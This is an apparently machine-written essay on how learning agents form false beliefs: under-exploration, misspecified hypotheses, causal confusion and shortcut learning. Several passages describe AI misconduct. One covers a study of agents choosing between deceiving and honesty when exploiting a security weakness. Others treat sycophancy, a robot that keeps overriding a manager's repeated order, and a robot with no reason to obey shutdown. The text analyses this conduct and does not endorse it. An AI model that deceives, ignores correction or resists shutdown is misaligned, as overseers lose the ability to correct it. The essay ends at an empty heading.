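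An agent that can act would try full speed, skid and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an overestimate can even help such an agent by leading it to collect data where its knowledge is poor. An offline agent never gets that correction, so their method restricts it to actions similar to those in the record. According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods either keep the agent close to its data or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. As a result, the agent may pass over a better action that is missing from the record.

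### Evidence the agent stops collecting

An agent that can act can test its estimates, but only for the actions it takes. Suppose the robot has a known route that gives a reward of 0.5 per trip and an unknown route that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The unknown route is better on average. The robot doesn't know this probability and starts with a uniform prior over it, so its first estimate is 0.5. It always takes the route with the higher estimated reward and tries the unknown one when they tie.

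After s successes and f failures, its estimate for the unknown route is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The robot's estimate of the unfamiliar route's chance of success is at least 0.5 as long as failures don't outnumber successes. When they first do, the robot switches to the known route. It then learns nothing more about the unfamiliar one, so its estimate doesn't change and it never goes back.

Let h be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. With probability 0.4 this happens on the first trip. With probability 0.6 the first trip succeeds, and failures then have to gain one step to draw level and another to get ahead, each with probability h. So

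$$h = 0.4 + 0.6h^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because successes tend to outnumber failures over time, there is some chance that failures never lead, which rules out 1. The robot therefore permanently abandons the better route with probability 2/3, which matches the gambler's-ruin formula (0.4/0.6). The chance that it does so after a single trip is 40%.

Now suppose the unknown route actually succeeds with probability 0.4. The robot starts with an estimate of 0.5 and keeps taking the route until failures outnumber successes, which is certain to happen and takes five trips on average. The robot corrects an overestimate because it keeps using the route and seeing the results, but if it underestimates a route, it stays away and gets no evidence to correct the error.

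After one failure, the robot estimates the route's success rate at 1/3. That estimate is correct given its prior, since among all the routes the prior allows for, those that fail on the first trip have an average success rate of 1/3. The fault lies in its rule for choosing routes, which gives no weight to what the robot would learn from another trip.

Starting with an inflated estimate makes the robot less likely to abandon the better route. If it begins as though it had already seen four successes, it gives up only when actual failures outnumber actual successes by five, and the chance of that falls to (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. But if the route is really the worse one and succeeds only 40% of the time, the robot will take it 25 times on average before stopping, instead of five.

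How much an agent should explore depends on how often it will use what it learns. *Finding the Optimal Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off Online through Bayesian Risk Estimation and Minimization*, by Jamieson, How and Girdhar, describes a simulated clinical trial that divides 423 patients among four treatments, after which everyone else receives the treatment that did best. Continuing to test treatments that look inferior harms patients in the trial but makes it less likely that everyone else will receive a worse treatment. The algorithm in the paper takes the size of that later population into account when it explores.

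Researchers call such choices bandit problems, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The robot's kind of failure can also occur with other numbers. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), which studies self-interested agents who learn from one another's results, concludes that there is typically some positive probability that learning fails.

### When the best plan is to stop learning

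Planning ahead reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. A shop that doesn't know how much customers will pay can find out only by trying different prices. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that even with unlimited time, a seller who follows the best possible policy is not certain to learn what customers will pay.

Suppose the seller's current price earns 0.5 a day. A new price would earn 1 on some days and nothing on others, with an average of either 0.6 or 0.2. She discounts future earnings by 10% a day. If she thinks the higher average has probability b, a one-day trial costs her 0.3 − 0.4b on average. It could gain her at most 0.9b, and only if that day revealed the true average. So a trial can't be worthwhile once b is below about 23%. If b starts at 50% and the first two days at the new price earn nothing, b falls to 20%, and she then keeps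 the old price forever, even if the new one averages 0.6.

The seller has done nothing wrong by her own standards, since more evidence would have cost more than she could expect to gain from it. The same reasoning does not justify a robot quitting after one failed trip if it will choose between the same two routes for years.

Other people can make learning harder still. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers may turn down a price to influence what the seller charges next. The seller then often does best to post prices that teach her nothing useful.

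### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A self-confirming belief is a false belief that leads to actions whose results never contradict it. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine built a theory of games around this idea. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything they observe. They can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a baker might stay out of a town because she believes that the existing bakery would start a price war. If the owner would actually leave his prices alone, she will never find out by staying away. (A related concept, Berk-Nash equilibrium, covers learners whose hypotheses are all false.)

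Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered selective experience as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose the robot's unknown route gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, so that on average it is exactly as good as the known route. By the gambler's-ruin formula, failures are certain to outnumber successes at some point, and the robot will end up on the known, steady route. An observer might conclude that the robot dislikes risk, although its rule contains no such preference.

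Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample an option less when they think it is worse, but don't avoid it completely. These learners still get fewer chances to correct an underestimate than an overestimate of the same size.

People also fall into this kind of trap when they generalise. In experiments that Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis published in 2018, participants chose whether to approach or avoid items with several features, and saw an item's payoff only if they approached it. Many judged items by one feature when the payoff depended on a combination. They avoided every item with the feature they thought was bad, including good items, and so never saw the evidence against their rule. Several changes to the task that should have helped did not reliably free them from the trap. A robot that skidded once beside a door and then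 avoided all floors beside doors would be making the same mistake.

### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It gives some prior probability to every environment a computer program could describe, then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Unlike the warehouse robot facing an oil leak, it never fails simply because it left a computable truth out of its hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even this agent can go wrong forever.

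A "dogmatic" prior can be built around any fixed policy, such as always taking the detour. It gives a high probability to one particular environment, in which everything looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but the first departure leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts exactly the same observations as the agent's other hypotheses taken together, so Bayes' rule leaves its probability unchanged, however long this continues.

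A dogmatic prior might keep the agent about 91% sure that it is in the feared environment, where departing from the policy earns nothing. If rewards range from 0 to 1, departing is then worth at most about 0.09, so the agent will follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It departs only when its prospects under the policy become so poor that it has little to lose.

Leike and Hutter describe bad priors like this one as unlucky or adversarial, but their proof shows that a bad prior is worse for an agent than for a pure predictor. A system that only predicts a computable sequence sees the next item whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes a limited number of errors. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what its other actions would have led to.

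Some deliberate exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that assigns 91% probability to the feared environment would sometimes act on a hypothesis from the other 9% and discover that nothing terrible happens. If the punishment is real, however, this could be a permanent mistake.

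### Under-exploration in language models

Language models acting as agents also often commit too early. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find good solutions in three hidden environments. One was a curve with many moderate peaks and a single tall, narrow one. On that curve, a simple program that spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point it had found reached 94% of the maximum with 36 queries. GPT-5 reached 85%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 30%. With 48 queries, the program reached 97% and GPT-5 reached 72%.

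Another environment was a tree in which some branches give high rewards at first and then stall, while others start low and rise steadily. This resembles the two-route problem, because an agent that judges the rising branches by their early rewards will never see the later ones. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum, while a simple program that chose branches partly at random found one worth 94%. The researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B closely and found that it would follow a branch to its end however low its rewards were. But another small model, Qwen3-4B, came within two percentage points of the program when given 60 queries.

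These figures come from one instance of each task, though tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the query budget among several independent runs and kept the best result. They had proved that this cannot improve on an ideal single run in these tasks, yet it consistently helped, which suggests that the models' single runs were far from ideal. Results improved further when a model periodically summarised what it had found and continued from the summary alone.

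The researchers designed the tasks to penalize early commitment, so the scores don't measure how often committing early does harm in ordinary work. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may explore better.

Training language models on bandit problems doesn't necessarily stop them from settling on an option too early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) tested models trained this way over episodes of 300 choices, and counted how often a model stopped choosing the best option for the rest of an episode. The trained models did this more often than the original model, and they settled sooner on whichever option looked best.

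## When none of the learner's hypotheses is true

Statisticians call a learner's hypothesis class misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. The warehouse robot has this problem when it meets an oil leak, because its only hypotheses are "dry" and "wet", and both are false. A learner that stopped exploring too early can recover if something makes it try again, because it can still consider the true hypothesis, but trying again can't lead the robot to the truth.

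Some misspecification is normal, since every practical model simplifies. The epistemic risk depends on which false hypothesis the learner ends up believing and how it acts on that belief.

### The least bad hypothesis

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If Q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and hypothesis θ gives that outcome the probability Q_θ(y), the divergence is

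$$D(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Take a coin that lands heads half the time, and a learner that allows only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. The divergences are

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.087 \qquad\qquad 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020$$

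In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that the posterior of a Bayesian learner concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for a learner with two hypotheses. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a running sum, and by the law of large numbers its average step approaches the difference between the two divergences. For the coin, the odds in favour of 0.6 grow roughly as

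$$e^{(0.087 - 0.020)\,t}$$

after t tosses. A learner that starts with equal confidence in both hypotheses and sees equal numbers of heads and tails is 66% sure of 0.6 after ten tosses and 99.9% sure after a hundred. More data raises its confidence and does nothing to correct it.

The data do count against 0.6, which predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. A result of 500 would be more than six standard deviations short. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, and 0.3 fits the data even worse.

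More evidence can also lead to worse decisions, because the learner settles on the hypothesis that predicts best, which need not be the one that leads to the best choices. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.20 on tails loses 0.10 on average with a fair coin, so the learner should refuse it. At the start, the learner puts the chance of heads at 0.45, halfway between its hypotheses of 0.3 and 0.6, and refuses. By the time it has seen 12 heads in 24 tosses, its estimate has passed the break-even point of about 0.545, and it starts to accept. If it had kept to 0.3, the less accurate hypothesis, it would have gone on refusing and lost nothing.

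Sometimes the learner never settles on one hypothesis. If it considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, a fair coin is equally far from both. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around ten, which gives odds of nearly 60 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner keeps going from almost certain of one hypothesis to almost certain of the other.

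### When actions change which hypothesis fits best

The learner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but an agent that acts influences its data, so the least bad hypothesis can depend on the agent's actions. Esponda and Pouzo defined an equilibrium concept for this situation.

Start with a strategy, meaning how often the agent takes each action. Together with the true state of the world, the strategy determines what data the agent sees. Next, find the KL divergence of each hypothesis for each action x, and average over actions according to σ(x), how often the agent takes them:

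$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The agent can end up believing the hypotheses with the lowest average. If the original strategy is the best one for an agent with such beliefs, it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Actions the agent never takes have a weight of zero, and the agent gets no data about them, so self-confirming beliefs can survive even when the class contains the truth. A misspecified learner can also keep beliefs that conflict with data it sees every day, because every alternative in the class conflicts with the data more.

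Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such Bayesian learners converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It doesn't have to converge.

Their main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her average revenue is 68 or 20 and she should always charge 2. She doesn't know this, and assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which she has ruled out.

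If she always charges 10, she learns that she sells 2 units at that price, for revenue of 20. Every demand line she considers possible that is consistent with this predicts at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2, for revenue of more than 53, so she has reason to cut her price. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. It correctly predicts 34 sales at that price, for revenue of 68, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so she has reason to raise her price again.

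The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. Her best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and it predicts revenue of 66.67 at either price, so she has no reason to prefer one price to the other. Each time she charges 10, she expects to sell 6.67 units and sells about 2. Her sales vary with a standard deviation of only 1, so the shortfall should surprise her. But the line still fits best overall, because she rarely charges 10 and any line that predicted those sales better would fit worse at the price she usually charges.

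The mistake costs her only 1.33 per occasion on average, and it is hard to see in her accounts. She sells slightly more than expected at the low price and far less at the high one, but the effects on revenue cancel exactly, so her average revenue is 66.67, just as she predicted. She would have to look at each price separately to discover that her model is wrong.

Some false models do no damage. In another of their examples, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. If she estimates that rate by fitting a line to her income and tax, she gets the correct average rate on extra income at her level of effort, so she works as much as she should. If she instead divides her total tax by her total income and uses the result as the rate on extra income, she underestimates that rate and works too much.

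In a companion paper, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo extend the theory to agents whose actions affect their future circumstances. They describe a job seeker who doesn't realise that firms fire more people when new jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. They also show that experimenting can have negative value for such an agent, which can't happen in one-step problems.

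A false model can even help an agent that competes with others. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) study agents who play games while learning from the results. One agent wrongly believes that the outcome depends only on its own choice. It therefore acts as if it had committed to that choice in advance, and a rival with a correct model adapts to it. The monopolist can't benefit in this way because she has no rival.

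### An agent that cannot believe it will fail

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to AI systems. One of their models concerns an agent that chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty always pays V_H. Deception pays more, V_S, if it succeeds, and less, V_F, if someone detects it. An agent that puts the chance of detection at θ prefers to deceive when (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F is greater than V_H, which means when

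$$\theta < \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

The agent can only consider values of θ within some range. If it tries deception often enough, it settles on the value in that range closest to the true one. Xu and colleagues assume the true risk is above the threshold, which makes honesty the better choice, and they distinguish three cases.

If the whole range lies below the threshold, the agent always deceives, however often it fails, and if the whole range lies above, it is always honest. If the range spans the threshold, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not, because an agent that kept deceiving would learn that the risk is too high.

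Some numbers show how bad the first case can be. Let success pay 10, honesty 5 and failure −10, which puts the threshold at 5/20, or 0.25. The true failure rate is 0.6, but the agent can't believe in a rate above 0.1. It expects

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$$

from each attempt and actually gets

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -2$$

on average. After 100 attempts it has failed about 60 times, when its most pessimistic hypothesis predicted ten. It responds by becoming certain of 0.1, since every lower value fits even worse. It still expects 8, so it never changes course.

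Raising the cap to 0.3 would be enough to stop the agent from deceiving. It would still be badly wrong about the risk, but it would expect only 4 from deceiving, so it would choose honesty, which yields 5.

Xu and colleagues call an agent "brittle" if its range falls on both sides of the threshold. Once it is honest, it gathers no more evidence about detection, and a lack of evidence is as consistent with an optimistic belief as with a pessimistic one. The theory therefore doesn't rule out deception, which remains "rationalizable", a weaker condition than equilibrium. Brittleness is a more serious worry for an agent that forgets its results. A Bayesian learner that remembers them could not deceive forever in this case, because its failures would eventually push its estimate above the threshold, and it would then stop for good.

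### Beliefs supplied by the prompt

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and small models such as GPT-5 Nano. Each model chose repeatedly between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it. It gained 10 for a report, gained 100 for an undetected exploit and lost 100 for a detected one, so the threshold was a 0.45 chance of detection. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the results of the last ten. The researchers varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 1.

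The "overconfident" agents exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was certain and each attempt lost 100. The "pessimistic" agents almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. Agents with beliefs on both sides of the threshold exploited it less as the risk rose, but often failed to stop completely once the risk passed 0.45.

These results support the theory less strongly than they appear to, because the prompts gave the agents their beliefs. The researchers told the overconfident agent that it put the risk below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. A model that follows instructions will behave as the theory predicts whether or not the theory describes how it learns.

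The experiment shows that a few sentences from an operator can make these models ignore a run of visible losses. But the theory can explain deception that nobody asked for only if training gives models beliefs with a built-in cap, and the experiment doesn't show that training does this.

The intermediate agents are also hard to interpret. They were instructed to use the observed frequency of detection, kept between 10% and 60%. After ten rounds of reporting, an agent can no longer see any detections, so the rule may return it to its lowest estimate and lead it to exploit again. Their failure to stop exploiting could therefore come from a short memory.

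Xu and colleagues conclude that engineers should design agents that cannot represent the optimistic beliefs deception requires, for example by preventing a risk-assessing module from reporting a probability below some minimum. The protection would depend on the stakes. With their payoffs, a 90% minimum keeps the agent honest as long as successful deception pays less than 1,000. Above that, even an agent that believes it has a 90% chance of losing 100 would still deceive. A minimum can also cause false beliefs. A robot that could never put the chance of skidding below 90% would avoid dry floors too.

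### Possibilities the learner does not represent

The overconfident agent's model includes failure but assigns it the wrong probability. Unknown unknowns, such as the oil, are missing from the learner's model. The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning ignores uncertainty of this second kind because its mathematics excludes it. The field's standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Researchers typically assume that all three stay the same between training and use. Nothing unforeseen can happen under that assumption, so an agent gains nothing by preparing for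 unforeseen events.

More training can then make matters worse, because the agent learns to exploit whatever the model treats as fixed. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they say happened partly because people falsely assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and then acted as if they had contained the risk.

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because he thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A learner could partly do this by adding the hypothesis "something else" and assigning it a probability. But to apply Bayes' rule, the learner also needs to know how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. This is manageable for a coin, since "some other bias" still predicts heads at some rate. For the floor, "something else"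 might be oil, ice or a hole, so it gives no definite prediction about what the camera will show.

Lehman and colleagues suggest learning from evolution, which produces many different organisms, and those that can't cope die out. Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of European ships in the late 1980s and thrived there, although nothing had prepared them for those waters. This comparison makes evolution look somewhat more successful than it is, because the species that arrive and die out attract no attention. It also relies on a population that can survive the failure of many of its members, which doesn't help a single robot that has to avoid failing.

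*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) tries a different approach, in which someone tells the agent what it is missing. In its example, an artificial agent farms barley and knows about grain, fertiliser and rain. One harvest comes out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. Until then, the agent had no concept of fungus and didn't know it could apply fungicide, and it would probably never have learned either by planting more barley.

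The agent then adds the new variable and the new action to its model, and revises its beliefs about causes and rewards. It changes as little of the old model as it can, but it must never treat something as impossible when the evidence shows it has happened. It can't go back and check earlier harvests for fungus. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it began unaware of factors essential to that policy. The method assumes an expert who knows the whole problem and always gives honest, relevant advice. It also assumes that the agent's initial list of variables is incomplete and contains nothing false.

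Economists have a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, that old possibilities should keep their relative odds when a new one appears. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new one gets. If the robot is 90% sure of "dry" and 10% sure of "wet", and then learns that oil is possible and gives it 2%, the others drop to 88.2% and 9.8%.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent has no expert. It starts with a table of values for the states it knows. When an action takes it to a state that isn't in the table, it adds the state and gives it the average value of the known ones. If three known states are worth 4, 6 and 8, a new one starts at 6, and ordinary learning then adjusts that value.

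Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. For long learning periods, this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the limit is about ten times as large, so the limit on the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth.

The proof depends on a "homeland" assumption, that undiscovered states are very likely to be no better than the average known one. The algorithm must not underestimate any state, and this assumption makes the average an optimistic enough starting value. A new state can still be terrible, but the agent returns to its starting point after each episode, so it can only do badly there briefly. A robot may not be able to start again if, for example, it breaks by falling down a staircase it hadn't discovered.

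The agent also has to recognise when a state is new. In the spacecraft illustration, the craft leaves its home planet and plainly arrives somewhere else. But a robot that mistakes oil for water doesn't recognise that it has met something new, so it has no reason to add a row to its table.

Even an agent that notices something new may find its old knowledge useless. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues model an agent that learns to move around a two-dimensional world and then gains the ability to perceive a third dimension. They compare how long the agent takes to adapt with how long it would take to learn from scratch. If the times are similar, its previous learning has given it no advantage. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, tries to avoid the need for a complete true hypothesis by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

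### Misspecified models of what people want

Many AI systems learn their goals by observing what people approve of, choose or ask for. The hypotheses of such a system are about human preferences, and a false belief can lead the system to misinterpret the feedback meant to correct it.

Xu and colleagues give a small model of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. It represents the user's preferences by a single number θ, the chance that the user approves if it agrees, and assumes that the chance of approval if it corrects them is 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent a user who likes agreement but likes correction more.

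Suppose an assistant assumes that the approval rates for agreeing with a user and correcting them add up to 100%, but the user actually approves of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. If the assistant always agrees, it gets 60% approval, infers that corrections would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. It never tries the better response because it treats approval of agreement as evidence against correction. If the true rates are instead 20% for agreement and 40% for correction, the assistant can't settle on either response. When it agrees, it gets 20% approval and infers that correction would get 80%, so it switches. When it corrects the user, it gets 40% approval and infers that agreement would get 60%, so it switches back.

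In this model, honesty is the only stable outcome when users approve of more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements. For a correctly specified learner, it would be enough that users approve of corrections more often than agreements.

An experiment with the same six models tested this too. The user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct it, aiming for a high satisfaction score. The prompt did not dictate any beliefs, so the results are more informative than those on deception. Models were mostly honest where the theory predicted honesty. Their behaviour varied widely between runs when agreeing and correcting both usually won approval, and they switched between the two most often when neither did. But a model that simply repeated whatever had just worked and switched after a failure would show much the same pattern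 of switching, so the results don't show whether the models were doing this or acting on a false model of the user.

A more dangerous error arises when a person tries to correct the learner. Suppose the warehouse robot infers the manager's preferences from her instructions and considers only two hypotheses, that she wants speed or that she wants undamaged boxes. One route is both the fastest and the least likely to damage boxes. She tells the robot to stop using it, because it passes too close to workers. Under either hypothesis, this order is a mistake. If the robot thinks people give mistaken orders 10% of the time, the order has a probability of 10% under both, so the robot's posterior doesn't change.

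She repeats the order four more times. Each hypothesis now gives the whole record a probability of 1 in 100,000, but their relative odds have not changed. A robot that acts on inferred preferences instead of orders will conclude that she keeps making mistakes, and will carry on.

A little doubt about whether the class contains the true hypothesis would change this. Suppose the robot gives 1% probability to a third hypothesis, that the manager has some other objection to the route, and expects that she would then give the order 90% of the time. One order raises the probability of that hypothesis to about 8%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%.

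*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when people's orders are imperfect, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. The paper also studies how the robot's performance degrades when its model is wrong about which features people care about or how rational they are. It concludes that robots should err on the side of obedience.

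In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey examined whether a robot would obey an order to shut down. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows, and the robot treats her behaviour as evidence about it. A shutdown order should then persuade the robot that continuing would be bad. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions leaves the robot with no reason to comply. He argued that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

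## When a learned pattern is mistaken for a cause

A learner can be wrong about what its actions will do even when it has plenty of data and its hypothesis class includes the true hypothesis. This happens because data on which events occur together often fit several accounts of what causes what.

Suppose the cleaners put out a sign whenever the floor by the door is wet and take it in when the floor dries. After 1,000 mornings, the warehouse robot has these counts:

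| | Floor wet | Floor dry |
|---|---|---|
| Sign out | 100 | 0 |
| No sign | 0 | 900 |

The sign predicts water perfectly. But the counts fit equally well whether people put out the sign because the floor is wet or the sign makes the floor wet. A person rejects the second explanation because she knows what signs are for, but a robot that has only the table has no reason to, and a million more mornings like these wouldn't help it choose.

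The two hypotheses differ on what happens if the robot takes the sign away. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes finding no sign from removing it. P(wet | no sign) is the chance of water on a morning when the robot finds no sign, which is zero in the table. P(wet | do(no sign)) is the chance of water if someone removes the sign regardless of the state of the floor. If water is the reason the sign is put out, that chance is still 10%, because removing the sign doesn't dry the floor.

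As before, a robot gains 1 by crossing a dry floor and loses 99 on average by crossing a wet one. A robot that wrongly believes the sign makes the floor wet will carry the sign away and cross, expecting to gain 1, and will lose 99 on average. It could have discovered its mistake by removing the sign once and checking the floor, but it couldn't have found that test in records of mornings when nobody interfered with the sign.

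A hidden common cause, or confounder, produces similar correlations. Wet umbrellas in the staff rack would also predict a wet floor because rain causes both, but emptying the rack would not make the floor any drier.

### Distribution shift

The robot's mistake does no harm as long as the robot only looks at the sign and the cleaners keep to their habit. It becomes harmful under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a learner was trained in and those it acts in. Suppose a new cleaner never puts out signs. The floor is still wet on 10% of mornings, but a robot that relies on the sign now crosses every morning, losing 9 per crossing on average. A robot with a moisture sensor would be unaffected.

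Such a shift can happen when the robot moves to another warehouse or when conditions change over time. The agent can also cause one itself. When the robot carries off the sign, it breaks the link it learned between signs and water.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that keeps its losses within a bound across a large enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has only ever worked with one cleaner, which can perform perfectly without knowing what causes what.

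### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this failure its usual name in machine learning. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network had learned where stars appear, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved.

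At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It couldn't learn from the pictures that people meant shape. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for such shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze turned out to be smelling the paint.

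A medical example shows how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's score was the chance that it ranks a scan with pneumonia above one without. It scored 0.931 on new scans pooled from both systems and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

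The pooled score was misleading even for the hospitals the network had trained on. The network scored 0.805 on scans from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on scans from the National Institutes of Health alone. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled scans. A network could also identify which hospital a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it had the information to use that rule.

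Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which the two hospitals had either equal pneumonia rates or rates that differed tenfold. The tenfold difference raised the model's scores on new scans from the same hospitals but gave no such gain on scans from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but a model would produce this pattern if it relied on which hospital a scan came from, which predicts pneumonia without causing it.

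### When more input makes an imitator worse

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can match the driver closely by braking whenever the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is covered in the training images, the network has to learn from the road instead.

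A made-up example shows why ordinary testing misses this. A recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes in frames 41 to 50. The light in each frame shows whether the driver braked in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 98 frames, failing only in frame 41, when braking should begin, and frame 51, when it should end. But when the network drives by this rule, the light starts off, so the network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the network never brakes.

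To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several games and control tasks, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the agent that saw the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than an agent without it, but played worse. Across the reported tasks, agents with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as agents without it, or never did.

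In a driving simulation study by Dequan Wang and others, a network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99). But when driving in the simulation, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a great deal. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the imitator repeats its own last action.

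In the 2019 paper, De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by experiment. They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and favoured the inputs that went with high rewards. Because 30 inputs have over a billion subsets, they estimated a separate score for each input instead of trying every subset. In two control tasks, this method recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs.

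Trial runs are easy in a simulator, but a real car that tests whether to use the dashboard light as its cue to brake may hit someone. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations is safer, but it proved ineffective in the Atari games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor an expert to question. The method changes only each run's starting state and uses the results to mask misleading inputs. The paper applies it to two simple control tasks.

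### How a model can take its own actions as evidence

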